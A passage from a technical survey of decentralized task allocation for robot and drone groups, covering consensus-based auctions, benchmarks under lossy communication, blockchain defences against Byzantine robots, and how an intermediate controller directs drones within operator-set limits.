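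A unit that is outbid on a task gives up that task and every task it added later. For example, suppose a robot's bid for an observation point is 20 minus the number of minutes it will take to get there. Robot 1 is 3 minutes from A, A is 4 minutes from B, and B is 5 minutes from C. It plans to visit them in that order, so it bids 17 for A, 13 for B and 8 for C. Robot 3 then bids 15 for B. Robot 1 keeps A but releases both B and C, because it had calculated its bid for C assuming it would come from B. Going straight from A to C takes 6 minutes, so robot 1 can now reach C in 9 minutes and bids 11. If it had kept its old bid of 8, another robot could have taken C with a bid of 10, although robot 1 would have got there sooner.

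Releasing tasks makes the lists harder to merge. Robot 1's old bid of 8 is still on the other robots' lists, and a rule that always keeps the largest number would never delete it. CBBA therefore also tracks when each unit's information was last updated and uses a table of rules to choose which entry to keep. If robot 2's list shows robot 1 winning a task, and robot 1 sends a newer but lower bid, robot 2 accepts the lower bid.

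Designers also have to choose how long a bundle may be. With longer bundles, a robot can plan an efficient tour, but a few robots may end up with most of the work. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) tested this with ten tasks in simulation. With perfect communication, raising the limit from one task to twelve cut the robots' total effort by 19%, but the time until the last robot finished rose by 46%. A patrol that must save fuel therefore needs a higher limit than one that must cover every point quickly.

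The original CBBA exchanges lists in synchronised rounds, which are hard to arrange in practice. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues considered fixed-length rounds, but units sit idle if the rounds are too long, and some units miss them if they are too short. Waiting for every unit to reply also works poorly when links drop out. The team therefore developed an asynchronous version, in which each unit bids and exchanges messages on its own schedule and passes on only new or disputed information. In one test of this software, eight agents divided 35 tasks, with at most five each. The agents sent 956 messages before communication stopped, with most of the traffic in the first tenth of a second.

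### What the guarantees cover

Choi and colleagues proved that both versions converge to an assignment in which no two units take the same task, as long as the scores meet certain conditions. Brunet's thesis shows that even in the worst case, the total score is at least half of the best possible.

The three-robot example shows why the bidding has to end. No score is higher than robot 1's 9 for A, so no robot can outbid it, and A is settled once that bid has reached every robot. Of the scores that don't involve robot 1 or A, the highest is robot 3's 6 for B, so B is settled next, and robot 2 is left with C. Each bid needs at most $D$ exchanges to reach everyone, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the number of hops between the two units farthest apart. In *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014), the limit on total exchanges is the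 number of tasks times $D$, which is six for the three robots, though they needed only two.

The auction therefore gives the same result as a planner that repeatedly picks the highest remaining score. When each robot takes one task, this planner gets at least half of the best possible total. Each pick uses up one robot and one task, so it can rule out at most two pairs from the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same task. Neither pair can score higher than the pick, or the planner would have chosen it instead. The best total is therefore at most twice the planner's total. In the example, giving A to robot 1 for 9 points rules out robot 1 at B and robot 2 at A, which are worth 8 points each.

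The auction's total score can fall close to half of the best possible. Suppose robot 1 scores 10 at A and 9.9 at B, while robot 2 scores 9.9 at A and 0 at B. The auction sends robot 1 to A and gets 10 points, but sending robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A would get 19.8. Such cases seem to be rare, and Johnson, Ponda and colleagues cite earlier tests in which CBBA came within 93% of the best score. Both figures refer to scores the units computed themselves, so if a unit has the wrong position for a task, the guarantee applies to the wrong score.

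The proof also assumes that the network stays connected long enough for the bids to reach every drone. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) adds that CBBA and related algorithms need a stable membership for the bidding to converge, which a group losing drones doesn't have.

A unit also has to know when the auction is over. *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual rule, which is to stop when no bid has changed for more than $2D$ exchanges. But robot 1 also sees no changes when its link to robot 2 is down, so it can't tell a finished auction from a broken radio and may start driving to A based on a result that the others don't share.

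### When one task makes another more valuable

The guarantees for CBBA also require that adding a task to a bundle never makes another task more valuable. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*:

$$c_{ij}(b) \geq c_{ij}(b') \quad \text{whenever } b \subset b'$$

Many natural scoring rules violate the condition that a drone's bid for a task must not rise as it takes on other tasks. Suppose a point is worth 10, minus one for every extra kilometre the drone has to fly, and points A and B are 1 km apart. Drone 1 is 6 km from A and 7 km from B, while drone 2 is 6 km from B and 7 km from A. Drone 1 bids 4 for A, then 9 for B, because B is only one kilometre beyond A. Drone 2 likewise bids 4 for B, then 9 for A.

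When the drones exchange lists, each has been outbid on the task it added first, so each releases both tasks. Neither can now beat the other's bids with a single task, so both post empty lists. With the lists empty, they make their original bids again, and the cycle repeats forever. A person looking at the map would send one drone to both points, for a total of 13. Johnson, Choi and colleagues give a similar two-agent example and point out that a group has no fast general way to detect such cycles, because they can involve many tasks and units.

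Mirzaei and Esposito searched for failures with Alloy, a program that checks every case of a model up to a chosen size. The auctions failed to reach agreement only when the scores weren't submodular and units also released the tasks they had added after a lost one. The release rule therefore helps cause the cycle when scores aren't submodular, though it improves the result when they are. The models were small, with three units and two tasks in one case, so the search proved that a failure exists but didn't rule out others in larger groups.

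One way to avoid the cycle is to measure every distance from the drone's starting position. Drone 1 then bids 4 for A and 3 for B, while drone 2 bids 3 for A and 4 for B. The auction settles with one drone at each point, for a total of 8, because the scores no longer reflect that A and B are close together. Another way is to forbid a unit from ever raising its bid for a task, but then neither drone could bid above zero after the first empty round.

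Johnson, Choi and colleagues instead let each unit choose tasks by their true scores but limit the bids it announces. It never announces a bid higher than the lowest bid already in its bundle:

$$\bar{c}_{ij} = \min\left(c_{ij},\ \min_{k \in b_i} c_{ik}\right)$$

Each drone now announces 4 for both points. Drone 1 wins the tie and takes both, so the group scores its 13 points. If each unit always computes the same score from the same information, this version converges in at most $2N_tD$ rounds for $N_t$ tasks. If extra tasks never lower the total score, the best possible total is at most $2 + \varepsilon$ times what the auction achieves, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the scores are from being submodular. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is the original 50% bound.

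The new version also sends only changes to the lists, which saves messages on a reliable network. When messages may get lost, its designers recommend the older exchange, which resends every entry each round. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the limited bids to satellites that divide observations among themselves, because their scores aren't strictly submodular either.

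Limiting the bids doesn't help if a task's value depends on what other units do. Two drones that view a vehicle from different sides can locate it more accurately than either could alone, so the second view is worth more once another drone has taken the first. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) says that many realistic robot problems have such dependencies, which remove the performance guarantee and can stop the units from converging.

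### What holds the result in place

No machine assigns the tasks or verifies the winners. Robot 2 gives up A only because its own software compares 8 with 9 and applies the same rule as the other robots' software. If it ignored the result and drove to A anyway, nothing in the auction would stop it.

Robot 2 could also lie about its score. If it bids 10 for A instead of 8, robot 1 loses A and takes B, and robot 3 loses B and takes C. By chance this is the best possible assignment, worth 20, provided that robot 2 goes to A. If it doesn't, no robot covers A, and the others have no reason to go there because their lists show that it has a winner. Robot 2 could also bid 100 for all three points, which would leave robots 1 and 3 with nothing to do.

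The defences against Byzantine units don't catch this. A trimmed average would drop the highest bid, which an auction has to keep, and relaying would only ensure that all the working units hold the same false bid. To check the bid, the others would need to know robot 2's position, fuel and equipment, which they don't have to share in an auction. Even then, the position they check it against might be false. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) models delivery fleets in which some members fake their locations, attract tasks and leave them undone. It measures reliability by whether the tasks get done, because the units' own behaviour can't be trusted. A reconnaissance group could similarly reopen the bidding for A if no images of it arrive in time.

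Mirzaei and Esposito found that a dishonest unit can also keep the group from ever reaching agreement by bidding again on tasks it has already lost. They suggest that units sign their bids and record their neighbours' bids so they can ignore repeat bids, but neither measure helps against a false first bid.

False bids can outlast the unit that made them. In CBBA, a unit bids on a task only if it can beat the highest bid on its list, and if a malicious unit has left, no other unit withdraws its false bids. Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021) simulated this in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A malicious unit joined at the third step, placed huge bids on every task and left at the eighth. The group's total score fell to zero and stayed there after the unit left.

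In their own version, every unit resubmits its scores each round and adds at most one task, so a unit's bids disappear once it leaves. Without an attack, this version scored almost exactly the same as CBBA, and after the attack it recovered at once. But it needs synchronised rounds, and the other units could win no new tasks while the unit sending false information stayed in the network.

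## Simulations and laboratory tests with lost messages and false reports

The guarantees for auctions assume that messages arrive and that units bid honestly. Researchers have tested what happens when one of these assumptions fails, mostly in simulation and sometimes with small wheeled robots in laboratories.

### Six allocation methods on a lossy network

In September 2026, Lott and Honary published a benchmark on lost messages, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*. Four simulated robots had to visit ten targets on an open 19-by-19 grid. They knew all the target positions from the start, and a run ended once every target had been visited.

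The benchmark ran six allocation methods on each of 500 random target layouts under 25 communication conditions. Every message arrived in one condition, and the other 24 combined three kinds of loss with eight levels of severity. Random loss dropped each copy of a message independently, with a probability between 5% and 70%. Burst loss had the same average rates, but each link switched between good and bad periods, so losses came in runs. Under fading, delivery depended on distance and on random changes in signal strength. In total, the benchmark ran 112,500 simulated missions.

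Two of the six methods are auctions: CBAA, in which each robot holds one task, and ACBBA, the asynchronous version of CBBA. The other four work differently:

- In Performance Impact (PI), robots compare how much each task adds to their routes. A robot that loses a task keeps the later ones and recalculates their value.
- In HIPC, a robot plans for itself and for the teammates whose behaviour it can predict, keeps its own part of the plan, and settles the remaining conflicts by message.
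- In DMCHBA, each robot works out the whole team's assignment from the positions it knows about, and sends no bids.
- In DGA, a genetic algorithm, each robot keeps a pool of complete team plans, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and sends changed routes to the others.

The first three columns of figures below are averages over the 24 lossy conditions, with distances in grid steps. The last column comes from a separate test in which the robots planned before moving.

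| Method | Longest route | Total travel | Messages per step | Stable advance plans out of 100, at 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 100 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 100 |
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 | not tested |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 | 9 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 | 3 |

The longest route shows roughly how long the mission takes, and total travel shows how much energy the team uses to move. DGA's longest route was shorter than any other method's in 18 of the 24 conditions with lost messages. HIPC had the lowest total travel in 15 conditions and DGA in the other nine, partly because both gave more of the work to fewer robots.

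Losing messages slowed the best methods only a little. When 40% of messages were lost at random, DGA's longest route grew from 21.9 steps to 24.4. But DGA needed 9.6 seconds of computing per mission on a laptop, while DMCHBA needed 0.025 seconds, and the simulation didn't make robots wait for these computations. On a small drone's processor, the difference in computing time could matter more than the difference in their longest routes, which was a third of a step.

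### Duplicate visits and unstable plans

A robot in the benchmark crossed a target off its list when it reached the target or received a report that placed another robot there. If the report didn't arrive, the target stayed on the list, and the robot might drive to a target that another robot had already visited. With the settings meant to minimise total travel, DGA averaged 1.15 of these duplicate visits per mission, HIPC 1.28 and PI 3.41. PI's robots therefore made about a third more visits than the ten they needed. PI had the third-lowest total travel when every message arrived, but the highest average when messages were lost.

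The robots visited all ten targets because they kept replanning and the run continued until they had finished. In the stricter test of advance planning, the robots stood still and exchanged messages for up to 500 rounds. Lott and Honary counted a plan as viable if it assigned each target to exactly one robot, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds.

With no messages lost, HIPC, DMCHBA and DGA produced stable plans for all 100 layouts, ACBBA for 98 and PI for 70. With half the messages lost, HIPC and DMCHBA still produced stable plans for all 100, but the other three almost always failed. ACBBA reached a viable plan for 35 layouts but kept it for only nine, and DGA reached one for five. In this test, DGA's robots sent complete plans in fragments, and a receiver could use a plan only if every fragment arrived, which probably explains much of DGA's drop.

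The two perfect scores depend on how the test was set up. All the robots started with the same correct list of targets and positions, so DMCHBA's robots could each compute the same answer without sending messages that could be lost. HIPC's predictions also benefit from shared data. Once the robots were moving and their position reports could go missing, DMCHBA averaged 1.71 duplicate visits per mission. Drones that disagree by eighty metres about where a truck is would start with worse data than either method had in this test.

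In the benchmark, each robot announced that it was about to enter a cell so that the others would keep out. Lott and Honary allowed these announcements to arrive late but never to be lost, even in runs where 70% of other messages were. The results therefore show how well the robots divided their work, but not whether they could have avoided collisions if the announcements had been lost as often as other messages. The main tests also had no obstacles, no new targets and no robots dropping out.

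### Sending fewer messages

Congestion is one cause of lost messages, so a group may lose fewer if it sends fewer. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a CBBA auction in which each unit broadcast only when its list of bids or winners had changed, instead of in every round. In simulations with 5 to 50 units, this cut broadcasts by up to 52% when each unit could take one task and by up to 45% when it could take three, without changing the distance travelled.

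The proof that the auction still reaches agreement assumes a fixed, connected network that loses no messages. This version and the limited-bid auction both suit a reliable network because they send only changes. If a unit's last broadcast is lost, nothing prompts the unit to send the information again.

In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026), robots reopen negotiations when a task's value changes sharply or two robots compete for the same important task. Otherwise, a timer triggers negotiations at intervals that shorten when conflicts are frequent. In a simulated rescue mission with 20 robots and 100 victims at a time, the robots sent 27,853 messages over 50 runs, about a tenth of the 271,415 sent with standard CBBA, and rescued 46% more victims.

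The control software, which lets a robot retry a failed action without consulting the group, accounts for the extra rescues. Aznar and colleagues also tested a version that used the same software but negotiated every 100 seconds instead of when triggered by events. It rescued slightly more victims and sent 81,153 messages, so the event triggers cut messages by two thirds. With 500 victims, standard CBBA rescued 23% more people but sent about 34 times as many messages. No messages were lost in any of these runs.

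### Planning on the move

Units that start out of radio range of one another can't finish an auction before they leave. *CC-OPI* tested this with ten simulated drones delivering supplies to 30 places before set deadlines. Their radios reached 250 metres, and most drones started with no neighbour in range. When the plan was fixed before take-off, each drone in effect planned alone.

| Method | Tasks reached in time | Messages per completed task | Total flight distance |
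|---|---|---|---|
| PI, every drone in contact | 84% | 5 | 58 km |
| PI, plan fixed before take-off | 60% | 4 | 76 km |
| PI, replanning in flight | 73% | 72 | 93 km |
| CBBA, replanning in flight | 71% | 123 | 97 km |
| Fixed territories | 72% | 49 | 119 km |
| CC-OPI | 79% | 55 | 105 km |

Just letting the drones renegotiate in flight recovered about half of what PI lost when the radio range shrank. CC-OPI adds three rules to this. Drones give lower scores to tasks far from their own starting area, which discourages several of them from crossing the map for the same task. No drone can take over a task that another is already serving or is about to reach. The distance penalty no longer applies when a neglected task nears its deadline.

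The ban on takeovers addresses a problem with running CBBA in flight. Each time drones regained contact, they compared bids and reassigned tasks, and tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per run, compared with 19 under CC-OPI. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a CBBA drone that loses one task also releases all its later ones, and each release counts. Even so, CBBA's drones sent more than twice as many messages per completed task as CC-OPI's.

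Replanning in flight therefore saves tasks but requires more transmissions and longer flights. CC-OPI broadcasts reached an average of only 0.25 receivers each, so most reached none. In combat, even a broadcast that reaches no receiver can reveal a drone's position to a listening enemy.

### Staking tokens on a report

All the robots described so far were honest. A group can deal with dishonest ones by comparing its members' reports and giving less weight to those that disagree with the rest. The trimmed average does this separately in each round. A reputation system also keeps a record of past disagreements, so a member that keeps sending false reports gradually loses influence.

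*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested such a system on up to 24 physical robots. The robots wandered over a 1.9 by 1.9 metre floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of it was white. The correct answer was 25%. Up to nine of the 24 robots were Byzantine and always reported 0%, as a robot might if it were stuck on a black tile with its wheels spinning.

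The robots recorded their reports on a *blockchain*, a ledger of which every member keeps a copy. Each block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without invalidating everything after it. The robots on a fixed list took turns adding blocks. A program stored on the ledger, known as a smart contract, applied the same rules to every report:

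1. A robot pays a stake of 40 tokens to submit a report.
2. When the contract holds as many reports as there are robots, it discards those too far from the group's current average and averages the rest to get a new one.
3. Robots whose reports were accepted get their stakes back, plus an equal share of the stakes that the others lost.

If the contract rejects three reports out of 16, for example, the 13 other robots each gain about nine tokens. Every robot also receives a basic allowance so that all of them can take part at the start, but these payments come at longer and longer intervals. A robot whose reports keep being rejected soon can't afford to send more.

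When nine of the 24 robots were Byzantine, the group's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been about nine points too low. With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 points, so the ledger hardly reduced accuracy. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with physical robots and 20 times in simulation. They also simulated groups of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, and the median error stayed below three points.

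Nine Byzantine robots out of 24 exceeds the bound $N \geq 3B + 1$, which allows at most seven. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the Byzantine robots on the tiled floor only sent false readings. They didn't try to corrupt the ledger or send different versions of a report to different neighbours.

A contract written for tile counts can't check a report about a truck, so Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) proposed a general contract that designers can adapt to other kinds of observation.

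### Liars who wait

A Byzantine robot could also behave well until it had built up tokens, then start to cheat. Strobel and colleagues expected this to do limited damage, because even a robot with many tokens must send reports close to the group's average for them to be accepted. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) found a more serious risk in experiments where robots trained a shared machine-learning model and earned tokens for useful contributions. Byzantine robots that began by sending good contributions ended up with more tokens than the honest robots, most clearly when there were three or more Byzantine robots. As honest robots ran out of tokens, fewer could contribute, and the Byzantine robots gained control of the shared model.

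*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, November 2026) describes another way around the token system. In one simulated version, the contract rejected any report more than ten points from the average. Byzantine robots could read this limit in the contract, so they always reported nine points below the average. The contract accepted their reports, and the group's estimate drifted towards zero.

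The alternative lets members vote to expel one another. Each robot can apply its own test for cheating in private, so the detection rules are no longer public. Robots may join without a vote, but a newcomer can't vote on expulsions until it has contributed a set number of valid reports. In simulation, the robots checked one another about every eight minutes. If at least half of them, and at least five, called for a vote, each eligible robot submitted a list of suspects. The contract then expelled any robot that was named on at least half the lists and had at least five votes against it.

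In the hardest test, the group started with 12 honest robots, and every newcomer was Byzantine. Two arrived at each of several set times, and two more for every robot expelled. The Byzantine voters named the honest robots whose reports were closest to the average. The outcome depended on how long newcomers had to wait for a vote:

- When a newcomer could vote after one valid report, Byzantine robots voted out the honest ones, and their share of the group rose as high as 100%.
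- When it needed ten valid reports, the Byzantine share still peaked at 80%, but fell below a third by the end.

A group that is 80% Byzantine far exceeds the limit in any voting proof. This one could recover because most of the Byzantine robots had no vote yet, and because only the original 12 robots could add blocks to the ledger. The recovery also came in the last 15 minutes of the hour, when Zakir and colleagues had stopped adding Byzantine robots, whereas an enemy might keep adding them.

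They repeated this test with physical robots, starting with eight and allowing up to 24. The number of robots in the group fell much as it had in simulation, but they ran each of the four settings only once, so the test shows little more than that the software works on real machines.

### When the honest robot is the odd one out

All these systems treat disagreement with the group as evidence of a fault, but sometimes a robot disagrees because the group is wrong. Zakir and colleagues ran the older token system on a group of eight robots, half of them Byzantine from the start, and the Byzantine robots pulled the average close to zero. Honest robots that joined later correctly reported about 25%, but this was too far from the average, so the contract rejected their reports and the group never recovered.

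Honest robots can also be penalized when most of the group is honest. In one simulated run by Strobel and colleagues, two honest robots sent poor estimates early on, when they had crossed only a few tiles. They lost their stakes and earned much less than the other honest robots from then on. Zakir and colleagues made the task harder by placing the white tiles in two corners, so that a robot's estimate depended on where it had been. Their voting system expelled some honest robots because their reports differed too much from the others. It also treated three nearly identical reports as a sign of collusion. Some honest robots were expelled under this rule, since their reports become more alike as they approach the right answer.

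Reconnaissance makes this problem worse. On the tiled floor, all the robots measured the same quantity, so a large disagreement usually meant that one of them was wrong. Drones over a valley look at different places from different angles. If drone 2 sees a truck under the trees and the other three see only an empty road, drone 2 will appear to be wrong when their reports are compared. Under a token system it would lose its stake, and a drone that often had the best view could run out of tokens first. The group could send another drone to look before penalising drone 2, but this takes flying time, and the truck may have left by then.

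### What enforcement costs

In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the ledger used less than 1% of the robots' Wi-Fi capacity. Each robot sent an average of 2.1 kilobytes per second, or 72.5 megabytes in total. A long-range radio under jamming may have far less capacity to spare. The ledger put a heavier load on the processor, raising average use from 5% to 31% on physical robots with small 1 GHz computers.

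Strobel and colleagues avoided Bitcoin's method of adding blocks, in which computers compete to solve puzzles, because it needs too much energy for small robots. They didn't measure their own method's battery use, which can only be inferred from the load on the processor.

Delay is the more serious drawback for a combat group. The robots added at most one block every 15 seconds, and often fewer when they were out of contact. With a shorter interval, separated robots would be more likely to add conflicting blocks. Expelling a robot takes even longer. With a check every 500 seconds and a voting period of five blocks, a Byzantine robot could keep sending false reports for nine and a half minutes, even if the first vote against it succeeded. Strobel and colleagues suggest using the ledger for safety-critical information and leaving urgent decisions to each robot.

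The ledger can also stop working. After adding a block, a robot must wait before adding another until the number of further blocks exceeds half the number of robots on the list. If too few of the listed robots are left, none can add the next block. Zakir and colleagues observed such stalls after Byzantine robots had voted out honest ones, and the robots could then neither update their estimate nor expel anyone. Enemy fire that destroyed half of the original robots would have the same effect.

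In return, the group gets a record that is hard to falsify. Since every robot holds a copy, investigators could reconstruct which robot reported what from a single surviving machine, except for any entries that had not yet reached it.

### What the laboratory floor leaves out

The share of white tiles stayed fixed during each run, so an answer that took the group half an hour to agree on was still correct. If the group were locating a moving truck, the answer would be out of date by then. Strobel and colleagues note that a changing environment would need a contract that drops old reports or recognises real changes. Such a contract would have to distinguish the first robot to detect a change from one that has started sending false reports.

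The radio conditions were also mild. The robots' Wi-Fi reached several metres, but the software refused connections between robots more than ten centimetres apart, which often split the group. Within ten centimetres, the system lost no packets. In the benchmark by Lott and Honary, by contrast, up to 70% of messages were lost, but no robot sent false reports.

An opponent could combine lost messages with false reports. Strobel and colleagues warn that an attacker might exploit a network partition to gain a majority among the robots that remain in contact. An attacker who could jam selected links could create that partition without waiting for a ridge to block signals, and could choose which honest robots to cut off before a vote.

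## How an intermediate controller directs other machines

Votes and ledgers are slow. A group that needs nine minutes to expel a faulty robot can't use the same procedure to redirect a drone towards a moving truck. Decisions are faster if one machine, an intermediate controller, makes them for several others. Like a sergeant, it receives a goal from above, divides the work among the units below it, and reports the result.

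### From a goal to a report

Suppose a fifth drone joins the four in the river valley, and drone 3 becomes the controller of drones 1, 2, 4 and 5. The operator sends drone 3 a goal, which is to watch the bridge and the ford until 15:00. The operator also sets two limits: no drone may cross to the south bank, and none may use a weapon or jammer. Drone 3 then goes through these steps:

1. It splits the goal into three tasks: watch the bridge, watch the ford, and relay radio traffic over the ridge.
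2. It asks which drones are available. All four reply, but drone 4's battery is at 40%.
3. It sends drone 1 to the bridge, drone 2 to the ford and drone 5 to the ridge, and keeps drone 4 in reserve.
4. It tracks progress through a short report from each drone every minute.
5. When drone 2 misses three reports in a row, it sends drone 4 to the ford.
6. It tells the operator that drones are watching both crossings, that the ford was unwatched from 14:12 to 14:19, and that drone 2 is missing.

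Drone 3 can split the goal only if "the ford" matches something on its map. Young and Kott give the example of a person telling robots to watch "a shed in the back" before the robots have mapped the building. They also describe a playbook, from which the operator picks a prepared plan and fills in the details. This avoids some mismatches because the operator can choose only terms that the machines already use.

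Replacing drone 2 is a guess, because it may only be behind the ridge. If so, two drones end up watching the ford, which wastes a drone but does no harm. For a task that must be done only once, drone 3 would have to wait until drone 2's order expired before assigning another drone.

The operator also receives one final summary instead of four streams of reports, so if drone 3 has confused the ford with another crossing, the operator may not have the data to detect the mistake.

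### Contracts and rankings

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can assign tasks to one another, with a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic as its example. The machine with a task to assign is the manager, and the machine that carries it out is the contractor.

The manager broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task, lists which machines are eligible, specifies what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. In the traffic example, only machines with a sensor in the manager's area may bid, and they must give their position and the type of each sensor. The manager then awards the contract to one or more bidders. Contractors send interim and final reports, and the manager can end a contract early, which also ends any subcontracts. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

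A manager can choose bidders as a set, for example to spread several types of sensor across an area, so it could send two drones to view a truck from different sides. The auctions without an auctioneer handle this task badly because each bid is a single number.

If no machine bids, the manager can ask each one to report immediately whether it is busy, ineligible, or ranking other tasks higher. The manager may then relax its requirements if all the machines are ineligible, or wait and try again if they are busy.

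A contractor may divide its task and become the manager of the parts, so a separate hierarchy forms for each task. The same machine can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another. Bids are binding, and a machine may win several contracts at once. In Smith's simulation, machines carried out their contracts in the order they arrived, so an urgent task could wait behind a minor one. The protocol assumes that an underlying network delivers messages reliably.

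*Subroutine Allocation for Robotic Collaboration*, a US patent (Stilwell, 2021), describes a more permanent hierarchy with a "squad leader" robot. Software ranks the available robots by the features that matter for the task, such as processing speed, memory, radio strength or a forklift. It then picks a leader, sorts the other robots into layers below the leader, and drops any that can't contribute. The leader doesn't have to be the most capable robot, because that robot may be more useful doing the work.

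The leader broadcasts a query and sends a task command only to robots that answer, which saves energy and reduces radio traffic. Each robot then reports its physical and electronic characteristics, and the leader checks whether that robot can do its part. If a robot stops reporting, the leader reassigns the work. A person can watch throughout and override the leader.

The patent's examples are civilian, such as a robot with a forklift carrying bread to a robot with a toaster. A patent isn't evidence that a design works, especially in combat.

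### What a hierarchy saves

If all 25 units in a group exchange reports with one another, each of them sends to 24 others, which makes $25 \times 24 = 600$ sender-receiver pairs. Now divide them into five groups of five, each with a leader. The four subordinates in each group exchange messages only with their leader, and the five leaders also exchange messages with one another. With $g$ groups of $m$ units, the number of pairs is

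$$2g(m-1) + g(g-1)$$

For five groups of five, this gives $40 + 20 = 60$, a tenth as many.

Radio changes this comparison because one broadcast can reach many receivers. If all 25 units are in range of one another, 25 broadcasts are enough for every unit to receive every report. The hierarchy needs 30 because each leader broadcasts twice, once to its subordinates and once to the other leaders.

The hierarchy regains its advantage on a mesh, where radios must relay messages. Suppose each radio transmits every message meant for all 25 machines once. Without the hierarchy, the machines' 25 reports take 625 transmissions. With it, only the leaders' five summaries have to cross the whole mesh, at 25 transmissions each. The 20 subordinates' reports and the leaders' five orders take one transmission each if the members of each group can hear one another directly.

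| | All exchange with all | Five groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver pairs | 600 | 60 |
| Transmissions, all units in range | 25 | 30 |
| Transmissions, mesh with relaying | 625 | 150 |

The hierarchy sends five summaries across the network instead of 25 full reports. If a drone in one group detects a truck, a drone in another group gets that information only if both groups' leaders pass it on. Young and Kott add that central planning puts a heavy computing load on the chief robot, which can be a problem for a small machine.

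### What a lost or faulty leader costs

Losing the leader of a group of five does more harm than losing an ordinary member, because the four remaining units still work but have nothing to direct them until a successor takes over. An enemy who destroyed all five leaders would leave the other 20 of the 25 units flying without leaders.

An enemy who can locate transmitters may also be able to pick out the leaders easily by how much they send, even without decrypting anything. Each leader takes part in 16 of the 60 sender-receiver pairs, while a subordinate takes part in two.

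A faulty leader can do more damage than a lost one, because its four subordinates keep working on the wrong tasks. If they relayed its orders to one another, as in the Byzantine generals solution, they would only ensure that they all follow the same order. If the leader, drone 3, mistakenly tells all four to cross to the south bank, they will agree on that order and cross together. To detect the error, they need to know the limits the operator set.

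### Choosing a successor

The simplest way to replace a leader is a fixed list of successors. Suppose drone 5 is next in line and takes over when it has heard nothing from drone 3 for 30 seconds. This needs no vote, but silence doesn't prove that drone 3 is gone. If the ridge separates drones 1 and 3 from drones 2, 4 and 5, the group has two leaders. Drone 3 directs drone 1, drone 5 directs drones 2 and 4, and both leaders may send a drone to the ford.

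The group could instead elect a leader by a majority of its original five members, as Raft does. Drones 2, 4 and 5 can then elect one of themselves, and the other two are too few to elect a rival. But drone 3 is already a leader and can keep directing drone 1. In Raft, units wait to act on an order until a majority has stored it. A controller that sends orders straight to its subordinates lacks this safeguard.

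Raft's term numbers help once the link returns, because units can then reject orders that carry an outdated number. But during the partition, drone 1 hasn't received the new number, so it still accepts orders from drone 3.

Leadership itself needs an expiry time. Suppose drone 3's term as leader ends after 60 seconds unless a majority renews it. A successor gives no orders until that term must have ended, allowing for differences between the drones' clocks, so the two leaders' terms can't overlap. Drone 3's orders must expire with its term too, or drone 1 could still be acting on one after the successor takes over.

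This safeguard can leave the group without a leader for a minute or more. If too few drones survive to form a majority, each must fall back on a default such as flying home.

Stilwell's design offers three options when a leader fails: a robot of equal capacity takes over, the next-best robot does, or several weaker robots combine their computing power. The first two require the surviving robots to share the same ranking of candidates. Since the ranking changes with the task, two robots with different versions could each select itself as leader. The third option avoids relying on one machine's processor but depends on the radio links between the robots.

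Winning an election doesn't give a drone the operator's authority to lead. The operator can grant that authority in advance by signing a list of the drones that may lead, with limits and an end time for each. The drones then elect a leader only from that list.

### When a subordinate should refuse

A subordinate can check its leader's orders if it holds its own copy of what the operator authorised. This signed mandate would name the permitted leaders, the area, the allowed actions and the end time. The leader signs each order separately. The subordinate can then make four checks:

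| Question | What the subordinate compares | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order authentic? | The signature with the keys of permitted leaders | Ignore it and report the attempt |
| Is it current? | Its term number, sequence number and expiry time with the latest known | Refuse it and send back the latest numbers |
| Is it within limits? | The area and action with the mandate | Refuse it and alert the operator |
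| Can the unit do it? | The task with its battery and equipment | Refuse it and give the reason |

Smith's protocol includes the last kind of refusal. A manager that has already chosen a machine can award it a task without asking for bids. The machine then accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, it gives a reason, such as not meeting the requirements or lacking the software for that type of task. The network uses a separate signal to report that a message arrived garbled. The manager should resend a garbled order, but if the machine can't do the task, the manager should look for another one.

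In Stilwell's design, a subordinate can discard its old commands when new ones arrive, which lets it respond faster and use simpler hardware. If it discarded them before checking that the new command was current, an enemy could erase its latest orders by replaying an earlier command.

The mandate catches only some bad orders. If drone 3 sends drone 4 to the south bank, drone 4 can refuse because the operator ruled that out. But if drone 3 sends it to the wrong crossing on the north bank, the order passes every check. A narrower mandate would catch more errors, but drones would also refuse sensible changes of plan when the operator was out of contact.

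A drone that refuses an order can keep following its previous one until that order expires. It may make sense for drones to accept an order to stop more readily than other orders, since stopping by mistake usually does less harm than attacking by mistake. Designers could let any member of the group issue an order to stop, but a single captured drone could then halt the whole group.

### Three levels in a wargame

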